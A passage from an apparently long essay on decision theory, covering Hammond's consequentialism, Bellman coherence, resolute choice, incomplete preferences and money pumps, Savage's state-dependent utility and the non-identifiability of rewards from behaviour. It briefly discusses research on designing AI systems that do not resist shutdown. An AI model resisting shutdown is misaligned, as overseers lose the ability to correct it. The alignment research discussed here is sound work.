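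The conclusion resembles the earlier one, but the assumptions have changed in two ways. First, a suitable rule only has to exist. Bob doesn't have to follow it, so Alice can apply the theorem to his pairwise choices without watching him in any larger tree. Second, consistency is no longer a separate assumption. Bob may revise his plan at every node, and Hammond defines Bob's actual behaviour there as the first move of the plan he has when he reaches it. Grilo reports that Hammond regards the paper as an advance on his original 1988 theorems.

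*Prerational Social Preferences with Risk, Uncertainty, and Enlivenment* (Hammond, 2022) gives the corresponding result for utilities when all probabilities are known. Suppose Bob's preferences are continuous, and he strictly prefers one lottery to a second, and the second to a third. Then his preferences are prerational if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of a utility function, which is again unique up to the choice of unit and zero.

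### Trees with impossible branches

Hammond's only restriction on the domain is that every branch of a chance node must have positive probability. Without this restriction, only agents that are indifferent between everything would satisfy the conditions.

Hammond (1992), in *Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games*, illustrates the problem with a small decision tree. In a version with fruit as the outcomes, Bob's utilities for an apple, a banana and a cherry are 2, 1 and 0. A chance node gives him a banana with probability 1 and leads, with probability 0, to a decision node where he can take an apple or a cherry.

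1. Bob has two plans, one of which takes the apple at the decision node and the other the cherry. Both give him a banana for certain.
2. The plans have the same consequences, so if we judge them by their consequences, both moves are acceptable at that node.
3. By consistency, both moves are also acceptable in the subtree alone, where Bob simply chooses between an apple and a cherry.
4. He must therefore be indifferent between them.

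Alice could replace the apple and the cherry with any two lotteries, so Bob must be indifferent between all lotteries. Only trivial utility functions are left, whatever his original preferences were. Extra experiments usually help Alice narrow down Bob's utilities, but with these, nobody who has preferences could count as consistent.

Consequentialism as stated above concerns only the lotteries Bob may end up with. The second step uses a slightly stronger condition, which also requires two moves to be equally acceptable if they do not change the overall lottery. Someone who works backwards from the end of the tree can avoid the conclusion by taking the apple at the decision node, because the overall lottery is still a banana for certain. The difficulty is for theories that treat a tree as a single choice between complete plans, a simplification that von Neumann recommended and much of decision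 theory adopted.

The simplest remedy is to prune every branch with probability 0. Bob doesn't need to decide in advance what he would do in a situation that can't arise, so pruning these branches seems to lose nothing for a single agent.

Pruning doesn't work for games, however. Suppose Alice can stop, in which case she and Bob get 1 each, or pass the move to Bob, who then chooses between 2 each and 0 each. If she expects him to choose 0, she does best to stop. Bob's node is then reached with probability 0, so his plan to choose the worse outcome doesn't lower his payoff, and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. We can't prune Bob's node, because Alice's decision to stop depends on what she expects him to do there.

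For such cases Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, replaces zero with an infinitesimal ε, a number greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. In the tree with the banana, Bob's plans are now worth

apple plan: (1 − ε)·1 + ε·2 = 1 + ε

cherry plan: (1 − ε)·1 + ε·0 = 1 − ε

so only the apple is acceptable. Hammond adds the condition that infinitesimal chances may break ties but may not reverse a strict preference. An agent that satisfies all the conditions then compares plans by their ordinary expected utilities, turns to the terms in ε if these are equal, and then to the terms in ε², and so on. It uses the same utility function at every stage. The infinitesimals need to be numbers that can be multiplied, because the chance of two independent events with probability ε is ε². Game theorists had proposed several simpler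 ways to extend probabilities, but Hammond shows that these don't always determine the joint probabilities of independent events.

### The Bellman equation

Working backwards is also a way to check an agent that stores the value of each situation. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, discusses such agents in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*. In one of his examples, a player has ten turns to change a whole number between 0 and 99 using a few permitted operations, and only the final number earns points.

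Let u(s) be the points for ending with number s, and V(s, t) the most points the player can still get from number s at time t. If the game ends at time T, then

V(s, T) = u(s)

V(s, t) = the largest V(s′, t + 1) among the numbers s′ within one move of s.

The second line is the Bellman equation for a game without chance. For example, suppose a player with 23 can keep it or change it to 22, 25 or 70. The value of having 23 at time 5 must equal the largest of the values that 22, 23, 25 and 70 have at time 6. In a game with chance, the player compares expected values instead.

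The points appear only in the first line. The Bellman equation depends on which moves are possible, not on what the player wants, so Alice can check a table of stored values without knowing the player's goal. If the equation holds everywhere, she can read the goal from the last column of the table, and a player who always moves to the number with the highest stored value will get the best possible final result.

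A table that violates the equation can still produce coherent behaviour, although Wentworth treats the equation as a necessary condition for maximising some utility function of the final number. Suppose we take a table that satisfies the equation and add 10 to every value for time 5, leaving the rest alone. The table now violates the equation, but the player makes the same moves as before because all the options at that time have gone up equally. To find out whether the behaviour is coherent, Alice has to check whether any correct table would produce it.

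Wentworth considers an agent that chooses a cookie over a pizza, a pizza over a carrot and a carrot over a cookie. Such a cycle implies that the three have equal value to the agent. If the game continues after these choices, the value of each food includes what the agent can later do with it, so the best final outcome the agent can reach from the cookie must be exactly as good as the best it can reach from the pizza or the carrot.

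We can find which options must have equal value by drawing an arrow from each chosen option to the one the agent rejected. Two options must have the same value if we can follow arrows from one to the other and back. A second cycle of carrot, apple and date would share the carrot with the first cycle, so all five foods would have the same value. If we can follow arrows from every option to every other, the agent's utility function must assign the same value to all of them.

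### Values for outcomes and values for steps

These constraints disappear if utility can attach to steps along the way. Let r(s, t) be a reward for being in state s at time t. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s, t) = r(s, t) + the largest V(s′, t + 1),

and we can make it hold for any table by choosing

r(s, t) = V(s, t) − the largest V(s′, t + 1).

If the table gives 23 a value of 50 at time 5, but the best number reachable at time 6 has a value of only 40, a reward of 10 for having 23 at time 5 makes up the difference. If rewards can also depend on the action, they can be chosen to fit any policy, like the tailor-made functions discussed earlier.

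Wentworth concludes that coherence has interesting consequences only for long-range planning, because many paths can lead to the same final outcome, which must have the same utility on all of them. A reward for one action at one time affects nothing else, so we can adjust it freely.

But this reason doesn't depend on how far away the outcome is. Suppose someone wants to be out of debt in ten years and to behave honourably until then. The second aim concerns every step, but it still constrains behaviour if the same standard of honour applies each time. The maze rewards in the previous section work the same way, because a room has the same reward whenever the mouse enters it. A utility function seems to have content because it has to use the same values in many choices, whether these concern the distant future or the next minute.

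### Resolute choice

The main objection to Hammond's conditions is that an agent may have good reason to treat a node differently depending on how it got there. In the earlier tree, Bob gets nothing with probability 66%, and otherwise chooses between $2,400 and a 33/34 chance of $2,500. If he has the preferences common in Allais' puzzle, then before the tree starts he would rather gamble at the decision node, but he would take the $2,400 if that node were the whole tree.

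A naive Bob plans to gamble but changes his mind when he reaches the node. A sophisticated Bob foresees this and might pay in advance to have the $2,400 option removed. If he can't, he takes it too. Both satisfy consistency but break consequentialism, because they end with a 34% chance of $2,400, which they would reject if offered a direct choice between it and a 33% chance of $2,500. Hammond studied such agents in 1976. According to an abstract in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, he found that, under special assumptions, naive and sophisticated choices fit a preference relation only when they are the same.

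The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third possibility, resolute choice. A resolute Bob adopts the plan he likes best at the start and then carries it out, even though he would choose differently if he faced the decision node on its own. He ends up with the lottery he wanted and so satisfies consequentialism, but he violates consistency.

The economist Mark Machina also rejects the consistency condition. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) argues that risks an agent has already borne can still matter. When Bob reaches the decision node, he has escaped the 66% chance of winning nothing, but he did bear that risk. If he still takes it into account, he is comparing the same two overall lotteries as at the start, so he has no reason to change his mind.

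Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. She tosses, and the coin favours her daughter. If the mother treated this node of the decision tree as a new problem, she would again prefer to toss, and would keep tossing whenever she could. Yet it seems reasonable for her to stop after one toss.

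Hammond replies that consistency is almost a tautology. When Bob reaches the decision node, the subtree is the only problem he still faces, and his earlier intention does not by itself give him a reason to follow it. If he cares about having made a resolution, the consequences should include the resolution and whether he keeps it. In his interview with Mongin, Hammond similarly includes fairness in the consequences for each person. Receiving the treat after a fair toss would then be a different consequence from receiving it without one. The mother's preferences satisfy independence under this description, and she has no reason to toss again.

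Hammond accepts that consequentialism becomes a tautology if we may add anything to the consequences. He would rather people argue about which consequences are relevant. This seems reasonable for someone deciding what to do, but it creates a problem for Alice. The first condition covers every tree that can be built from the consequences, including one that ends in "the daughter receives the treat after a fair toss" although nobody tosses a coin. Hammond wants a complete theory to cover even entirely hypothetical problems, but Alice can't run an experiment on this one. Nor could she offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and "staying home when he could have gone to Rome", because Rome isn't one of the two options.

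If Alice leaves out the impossible trees, she may lose those she needs to show that someone's preferences violate transitivity or independence. If she again describes the consequences only by who gets the treat, she can run the experiments but will count the mother as inconsistent. She can still test whether fairness explains the mother's behaviour by telling the mother that the coin was weighted. A mother who cares about fairness should then want another toss, while one who merely sticks to her plans should hand over the treat.

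## Agents that no single utility function describes

Hammond's theorem shows only that an agent acts as if it could rank every pair of options. The agent's preferences may still be incomplete, meaning that for some pair it ranks neither option at least as high as the other. Such preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom. No single utility function can represent them, because it would assign each option a number, and any two numbers can be ranked.

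### Telling a gap from a tie

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley calls such a pair a preferential gap and contrasts it with indifference. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets another dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg, even though the egg with the dollar is clearly better than the egg alone.

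The small-improvement test distinguishes a tie from a gap in an agent's preferences. Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. If A and B were tied, an agent that preferred A+ to A would also prefer A+ to B. So if the agent prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B, its preferences have a gap between A and B.

The test assumes that indifference is transitive. Someone who overlooks a dollar when comparing the egg with the album might be indifferent between the album and either version of the egg, yet prefer the egg with the dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A). *Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact conditions of rationality under which arguments of this kind reveal incompleteness.

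Alice can't detect a gap in the owner's preferences from a single forced choice. So far, she has taken a choice of B over A to show that B is at least as good, but if preferences are incomplete, it shows only that A isn't better. Suppose the owner chooses A+ over A, A over B and B over A+. These choices form a cycle, like those of the Bob who went round apple, banana and cherry, but the owner doesn't have circular preferences. If the owner settled every gap by taking the option with the higher auction price, Alice couldn't detect the gaps from the owner's choices.

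### A set of utility functions

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed that a set of utility functions can do what a single one can't. If preferences over lotteries satisfy the other standard axioms, there is a set U such that

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected utility of lottery p under the function u. The agent strictly prefers p if every function rates it at least as high as q and at least one rates it higher. If the functions disagree, there is a gap. The set might represent a group that acts only when all its members agree, or one person who is unsure of their future tastes.

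For example, suppose Bob and Carol live together and have a preference as a couple only when neither objects. They have the utilities that Alice measured earlier:

| | Apple | Banana | Cherry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Carol | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

Alice offers Bob and Carol a banana or a ticket that gives an apple with probability p and a cherry otherwise. The ticket is worth p to both of them. The couple prefer the banana if p is 40% or less and the ticket if p is 90% or more. In between, Bob favours the banana and Carol the ticket, so as a couple they prefer neither. Improving a 60% ticket to 61% doesn't change this. If a single utility function described the couple, they would be indifferent at only one value of p, and any improvement to the ticket at that point would make them prefer it.

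Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. We could add a third person who values a banana at 0.65, the average of Bob's and Carol's figures, without changing the couple's preferences, because this person agrees with Bob and Carol whenever they agree with each other. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) gives the general condition. Two sets represent the same preferences only if they produce the same larger set when we take all positive multiples of their functions, add every possible constant to each, and then include all mixtures of the results and their limits. Leonetti proves this for finitely or countably many outcomes, and shows that the representation can fail when there are uncountably many.

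Alice can therefore recover the range from 0.4 to 0.9, but not the number of people behind it. She doesn't need to put Bob and Carol on a common scale, because nobody adds their utilities together. Adding someone with a trivial utility function changes nothing, since that person never objects. In *Comparative Incompleteness*, Karni and Vierø (2022) propose measures of how incomplete preferences are, and ways to elicit the degree of incompleteness that give people an incentive to answer truthfully.

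A set of utility functions can't describe every preference gap. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which the album, and Alice adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin lands, the owner doesn't prefer the contents of the left box to those of the right. But every utility function that values the dollar gives the left box a higher expected utility, so an agent described by a set of such functions must take it. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that rationality requires this choice. It rejects the rival principle, which permits taking the right box because its contents are sure not to be worse. An agent that followed the rival principle would have gaps that no such set could describe.

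### How gaps can lead to a sure loss

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for incomplete preferences in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson develops it in the book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). With the couple's fruit, it runs as follows:

1. Bob and Carol hold a 70% ticket.
2. A trader offers them a banana for it. They prefer neither, so they may accept.
3. The trader offers a 60% ticket for the banana. Again they prefer neither, so they may accept.
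4. They now hold a 60% ticket, although they could have kept the 70% ticket, which they both prefer.

The trader could take them from an 89% ticket down to a 41% ticket this way, but no further, because they prefer the banana to any ticket of 40% or less. An agent with circular preferences has no such limit on its losses.

The couple doesn't have to make either trade, so Gustafsson constructs a version in which their preferences do force them into a loss. The argument assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen afterwards, a principle that resembles Hammond's consistency condition. Taking the 60% ticket in step 3 then can't be irrational, because the only alternative is the banana. But the two trades together are irrational, so the mistake must be giving up the 70% ticket in step 2. Gustafsson concludes that agents must avoid such trades in general, and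 bases the new version on that requirement.

### Refusing what is worse than a past offer

A strategy is dominated if the agent could have followed another that is better by its own standards. Thornley argues that no theorem shows that every agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, although writers on AI safety often cite theorems as showing this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain an agent's beliefs and not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies but assumes complete preferences.

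Thornley thinks an agent can avoid the money pump for completeness by never choosing an option that is worse than one it turned down earlier. Following this rule, the couple would keep the banana after giving up the 70% ticket and refuse the 60% ticket.

The rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the couple turn down A to reach a choice between B and C. The rule forbids B because it is worse than A, so they must take C. This would go against their preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and the couple would have taken A because they could foresee that both later options were worse.

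Suppose the couple give up a safe option for a better gamble, and the gamble turns out badly. If someone then offers them a slightly worse version of the safe option, the rule requires them to refuse it, even though it is better than what they have. After a reader pointed this out, Thornley limited the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

Another critic objected that agents are also dominated when they pass up free gains. An agent can do this under a rule John Wentworth had proposed, which has it trade only for something it strictly prefers. If the couple held a 60% ticket, they would refuse to trade it for a banana, and so could not swap the banana for a 70% ticket. Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies, but *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) offers a rule that also avoids passing up free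 gains. The agent compares whole plans and follows one that isn't strictly worse than any other, including when seen from earlier points in the tree. The essay proves that an agent using this rule with backward induction neither accepts sure losses nor passes up sure gains, even under uncertainty.

### Whether the gaps last

Charlie Steiner, a reader of Thornley's essay, replied that an agent with a memory and gaps in its preferences will eventually look from the outside as if those preferences were complete. Another reader, Lucius, added that decision theory is only about outward behaviour, so it doesn't matter how the agent stores its preferences.

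The couple's trades show how this could happen. Each time they give up a ticket for a banana, they commit to refusing all worse tickets until the uncertainty is resolved. After giving up an 89% ticket, they will refuse any ticket below 89%, and an observer who first met them then would conclude that a banana is worth about 0.9 to them. Thornley concedes that a wide enough variety of past choices makes an agent act as if its preferences were complete, but says this might take a very long time or never happen.

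This matters to Thornley because of a proposal to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that don't resist shutdown. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that the gaps survive. In its example, a mule can't rank hay against water and picks a direction at random. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone the other way. The essay proves that when agents don't know what choices lie ahead, their preferences become no more complete if no new options appear, and more complete only to a limited extent if some do. A commenter on the essay replied that the rule just moves all the narrowing to the first moment. Both claims seem right. Someone who watches the mule once would conclude that it prefers hay, and would have to return it to the start several times to detect the gap.

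Perhaps the best reply to Thornley is that a single utility function is simpler. Anyone who can build an agent with a set of utility functions could pick one of them and do without the memory, so developers who aim only for capable agents may tend to produce expected utility maximisers. Thornley thinks this could well be right, but argues in the essay against a different claim, that an agent which starts with incomplete preferences will have to complete them to avoid losses.

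### Does avoiding exploitation require expected utility?

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds that the argument from exploitation to expected utility fails even if the money pump for completeness works, because no money pump supports the continuity axiom. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on. The agent isn't certain to lose by doing this, though it may look foolish, because the penny might prevent the outcome.

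Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds, contrary to Thornley. But Thornley asks whether an AI will decide by maximising expected utility, while Bales wants a model of its behaviour and defines preferences as dispositions to choose. That definition makes it harder to separate gaps in an agent's preferences from its habits for settling them.

Bales also doubts that advanced AI systems will avoid all exploitation. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no director has any. To exploit an agent, someone has to know about the flaw in its preferences and be able to use it. Fraud or threats may work just as well. Removing the flaw also has drawbacks. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and designs a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would pay to swap C for A, which its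 designer considers a change for the worse.

Bales concludes that the risk of exploitation will push AI systems towards approximating expected utility maximisers, mostly in situations they often meet. This conclusion is easier to defend than the original argument, and it allows preferential gaps between options that an agent rarely has to trade against each other.

### What Alice can recover

Alice's observations depend on how the couple resolve the gaps in their preferences. Suppose she counts only the fruit they end up with as the outcome, and can start over as often as she likes.

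| How the couple settle a gap | What Alice sees | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Carol always decides | they switch from banana to ticket at 40% | coherent |
| A coin toss decides who chooses | they go both ways between 40% and 90% | merely locally coherent |
| They keep whatever they already have | they refuse to swap in either direction | merely locally coherent |
| They pick at random but refuse anything worse than what they gave up | they go both ways at first, then refuse more and more tickets | merely locally coherent, though a short run may look coherent |

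To see why the last three aren't coherent, suppose the couple take a banana over a 60% ticket, a 50% ticket over a banana, and an apple over a cherry. The first two choices fit a non-trivial utility function only if it values cherries above apples, which the third choice rules out. All three choices together therefore fit only trivial utility functions, though any two fit some non-trivial one.

The couple waver between a banana and either a 60% ticket or a 61% ticket, but they never take the 60% ticket over the 61% ticket. Alice might instead attribute the wavering to noise, but in the logit model the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference in their utilities, so someone with noisy choices should often take the 60% ticket over the 61% ticket.

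It's harder to rule out changing tastes, because a couple who toss a coin to decide who chooses behave exactly like a person who has Bob's tastes on some days and Carol's on others. But a couple who have to agree may behave differently when Alice offers them three options:

- a banana
- a 75% ticket
- a coin flip between a banana and a 70% ticket

Bob would choose the banana and Carol the 75% ticket. The coin flip can't be best for anyone who prefers apples to cherries, because a banana would have to be worth both at most 0.7 and at least 0.8. Yet the couple might accept it as a compromise. It is worth 0.8 to Bob, who values the 75% ticket at 0.75, and 0.55 to Carol, who values the banana at 0.4, so neither alternative is better for both. The couple would then be an agent that doesn't choose a dominated option, but only a utility function that values cherries at least as much as apples could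 explain its choice.

If the couple could toss their own coin to choose between the banana and the 75% ticket, they would have no reason to accept this compromise, because they both prefer that toss to Alice's coin flip. If an agent with finitely many utility functions can randomise freely and avoids dominated options, each of its choices maximises some weighted average of those functions. A single utility function can then explain any one choice, so Alice has to compare several experiments to discover that no single function explains them all.

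Alice can test for memory by making the same offer after different histories. If she starts by offering the couple a banana or a 60% ticket, they may take either. If they have just given up a 70% ticket for the banana, they will always keep the banana over the 60% ticket. A single utility function could explain this as a tie between the two, which Alice can check by repeating the opening offer with a 61% ticket. If the couple still sometimes take the banana, it wasn't a tie. If she included past offers in the description of the outcome, she could no longer compare choices across histories, much as with Maurice.

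Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, study the case where researchers see only one choice per person. They give every option an upper and a lower utility, much like the 0.9 and 0.4 for the couple's banana, and show how to use aggregate choices to bound the distribution of both. They also show that researchers with an instrumental variable, roughly a factor related to people's choices but not to their tastes, can reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. They apply their methods to data from Ohio's 2018 midterm elections.

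## Separating utility from beliefs and mistakes

When Alice measured Bob's utility for a banana, she told him the odds of winning an apple and assumed that he believed her. Suppose he suspects her of cheating and thinks her 90% chance is really 80%. If he is indifferent between the banana and that lottery, Alice writes down 0.9, although the banana is worth only 0.8 to him. She could also get the wrong utility if Bob believed her but was bad at weighing chances. Alice sees only Bob's choices, which depend on what he wants, what he believes and how well he turns the two into a decision.

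### What Savage's theorem makes unique

In many choices nobody can state the odds. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory tries to find an agent's probabilities and utilities together, from preferences alone. A state describes everything the agent is uncertain about and can't influence, such as whether it will rain. An act gives the agent a consequence in each state. "$100 if it rains and nothing otherwise" is an act. If Bob's preferences over acts satisfy Savage's axioms, he ranks every act f by

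EU(f) = Σ P(s)·u(f(s)), summed over the states s

Expected utility is strictly an integral here, because Savage's axioms require infinitely many states. According to the theorem, the utility function u is unique apart from its unit and zero, and the probability measure P is unique.

Savage infers beliefs from bets. If Bob would rather win $100 when it rains than win $100 when a coin lands heads, he presumably thinks rain is more likely than heads. Two of Savage's axioms support this inference. One requires Bob to prefer the same bet whatever the prize, and the other requires him to rank prizes in the same order in every state that matters to him. Alice can test both axioms, but P is unique only if she also assumes that a prize has the same utility in every state, which she can't test.

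Suppose Bob thinks rain is 50% likely and values a dollar the same in any weather. Carol thinks rain is less likely, but a dollar is worth twice as much to her when it rains because she has to take taxis.

| | Rain: probability × utility of a dollar | Dry: probability × utility of a dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 |
| Carol | 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 | 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 |

We can turn Bob's beliefs and utilities into Carol's by halving the probability of rain and doubling the utility of every outcome when it rains. The probabilities are then 1/4 and 1/2, so we divide both by 3/4 to make them add up to 1. This multiplies the expected utility of every act by 4/3, so the order of the acts doesn't change. Bob and Carol will therefore make the same choice between any two bets on the weather.

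Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory*, give the general recipe. Pick any positive number c(s) for each state and set

P′(s) = P(s)·c(s) / Σ P(t)·c(t) and u′(x, s) = u(x)/c(s).

When we multiply the new probabilities by the new utilities, c(s) cancels, so P is unique only if we assume that utility doesn't vary with the state. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works out what we can infer without that assumption. Alice can conclude only that Bob gives a probability above zero to any event in which he cares what he wins. She also can't tell whether he values money more when it rains.

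### Aumann's objection and Savage's answer

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. A man loves his wife, who needs a dangerous operation. He can bet $100 on her survival or on the toss of a coin. Even if he thinks her chances are exactly even, he may prefer to bet on her survival, because $100 would be "somehow worthless" to him without her. An observer who infers his beliefs from his bets would wrongly conclude that he thinks she will probably survive.

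Baccelli calls the husband Mr. Smith and distinguishes four ways he might react to his wife's death. In each case, $x is worth x to him if she lives.

| Worth of $x if she dies | His probability that she lives | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| √x | 1/2 | no consistent beliefs |
| −x | 2/3 | her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| the same for every x | 1/2 | she is certain to live |
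| x/2 | 1/2 | she has a 2/3 chance |

In the first case, his apparent beliefs depend on the stakes. Suppose he can bet either that his wife will die, or that she will survive and he will win a one-in-five draw. If the prize is $100, the first bet is worth ½ × √100 = 5 to him and the second is worth 1/10 × 100 = 10, so he seems to think the second event is more likely. If the prize is $9, the bets are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he seems to think the first is more likely. In the second case, he has given up worldly things and would rather not have the money if she dies, so he prefers a bet that can't pay out to a bet on her death.

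Alice would notice something odd in these two cases because each breaks one of Savage's axioms. The last two cases satisfy all the axioms, so she would suspect nothing and get the agent's beliefs wrong.

Savage answered that Aumann had described the consequences badly. If we treat Mr. Smith winning $100 with his wife alive and winning $100 with his wife dead as different consequences, each may well have a fixed utility. But Savage's theory requires preferences over every way of assigning consequences to states, so Mr. Smith must rank an act that gives him "$100 with his wife alive" even if the operation kills her. Maurice's ways of staying home led to the same difficulty. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* considers three ways of handling such incoherent acts and finds that each restricts what choice experiments can reveal about beliefs.

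Baccelli adds that the redescription rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health.

### Asking about hypothetical odds

One response is to stop trying to separate utility from beliefs. For each state and prize, Alice can measure the product of probability and utility, and these products are enough to predict how Bob will bet. They aren't enough if Mrs. Smith wants her husband's opinion as a surgeon before agreeing to the operation. They may also stop predicting bets correctly when someone's beliefs change. If a trusted forecaster convinced Bob and Carol that rain was 50% likely, Bob would bet as before, but Carol would start to favour bets on rain.

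The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed to use this difference. Their method asks people to rank lotteries whose prizes include the state, such as an even chance of "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$0 and the operation has failed". The lottery supplies the probabilities, so the person's own beliefs drop out. Here is how it could work for the Mr. Smith in the last row of the table:

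1. Alice asks him to imagine that success and failure are equally likely. He is indifferent between an extra $50 if the operation succeeds and an extra $100 if it fails. A dollar is therefore worth half as much to him if it fails.
2. She then offers him real bets, and he is again indifferent between $50 on success and $100 on failure.
3. Since he makes the same trade-off in both cases, his real probabilities must match the imagined ones, and he thinks his wife has an even chance.

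If he had been indifferent between $50 and $50 in the first step, the same real bets would have shown that he thought success twice as likely as failure.

This depends on Mr. Smith really adopting the odds Alice asks him to imagine, and she can't check that he has if she uses only one set of imagined odds. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* finds that such a scheme doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because the result depends on which odds the theorist picks. Karni and Schmeidler's full method does guarantee one, but it also requires comparisons between lotteries with different odds. Hammond (1997), in *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains*, takes a similar approach with decision trees. He attaches hypothetical probabilities to the states and also lets the agent choose between hypothetical probabilities. The resulting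 utilities give a consequence the same value in every state where it can occur.

It is hard to count all of this as observing behaviour. Baccelli distinguishes three kinds of comparison. The first is a bet at Mr. Smith's actual odds, which is an ordinary choice. The second is a bet at other odds, which he might choose if he had different beliefs. The third is between facts, such as "$100 and my wife has lived" and "$0 and my wife has died", and nobody can offer him that choice. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences of the third kind when the agent can't influence the state, so economists must either give up on identifying beliefs or accept evidence that isn't choice. This seems right to me, although the method still relies partly on real bets, so it does more than ask people what they think.

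Mr. Smith's choices would reveal more if he could influence the operation. The amount he would pay for a better surgeon would show how much he wanted his wife to live, which small bets on her survival can't show. Dreze and Rustichini, in a survey of state-dependent utility, develop a theory for agents with such influence. But influence can also make bets less informative. An archer who stands to win $100 by missing the target may miss on purpose, so the bet reveals little about how good he thinks he is. An agent's beliefs can also depend on which act it chooses, and *Expected Utility in 3D* shows that if we allow this, infinitely many more combinations of belief and utility fit the same preferences.

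### When probability is not fixed either

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that avoids impossible acts altogether. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains how it differs from Savage's. Savage combines things by means of gambles, and so may ask Bob how he would like it to be sunny tomorrow if a coin lands heads, although no coin controls the weather. Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions, such as "it will be sunny" or "it will be sunny or cloudy", and keeps its actual beliefs about how likely each one is. If A and B can't both be true, then

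U(A or B) = [P(A)·U(A) + P(B)·U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Alice now asks for less, and she learns less. Set the utility of a proposition that is bound to be true to 0. Bolker proved that P and U represent the same preferences as P′ and U′ if and only if there are numbers a and c, with a positive, such that

U′ = a·U / (1 + c·U) and P′ = P·(1 + c·U),

where 1 + c·U must be positive for every proposition. The theory assumes that one can always divide a proposition further, but three kinds of weather are enough to show how the formula works. Take a = 1 and c = 1/2.

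| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |
| cloud | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| sun | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| rain or cloud | 3/4 | −1/3 | 5/8 | −2/5 |
| cloud or sun | 3/4 | 1/3 | 7/8 | 2/7 |

Bob ranks the propositions in the same order in both versions. In the first, he thinks rain and sun are equally likely. In the second, he thinks sun is three times as likely as rain, but he dislikes rain three times as much as he likes sun. With von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, Alice could measure the ratio between two differences in utility, but here that ratio changes from 1 to 3. Only propositions with a utility of 0, such as cloud, are sure to keep the same probability.

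The one exception is when Bob's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Then c has to be 0, because any other value would make 1 + c·U negative somewhere, so his probabilities are unique and his utilities are unique up to the choice of unit and zero point. But Broome points out that nobody has given an intuitive account of what preferences must be like for this to happen, so Alice would struggle to tell whether it was true of Bob.

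### Rational and anti-rational agents

Even if Alice knew all Bob's beliefs, she would have to assume something about how he acts on them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

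Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces π whatever the rewards are. So if Alice assumes nothing about how Bob plans, his behaviour rules out no reward function at all. Three pairs are especially easy to construct:

- **The rational agent.** The reward is 1 for whatever Bob does and 0 for anything else, and he always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This is the tailor-made utility function again.
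- **The anti-rational agent.** The reward is −1 for whatever Bob does and 0 for anything else, and he always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- **The indifferent agent.** Every reward is 0, and Bob's planner produces his actual behaviour regardless.

Every other explanation of Bob's behaviour also has an opposite, as the rational agent has the anti-rational one. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Then (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel. If Bob's behaviour fits a slightly careless person who loves apples, it fits equally well someone who hates apples and is slightly careless about getting what he hates.

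This matters for anyone who wants to act on Bob's behalf. Let V_R(π) be the expected total reward from following π. The regret of π is how far it falls short of the best policy:

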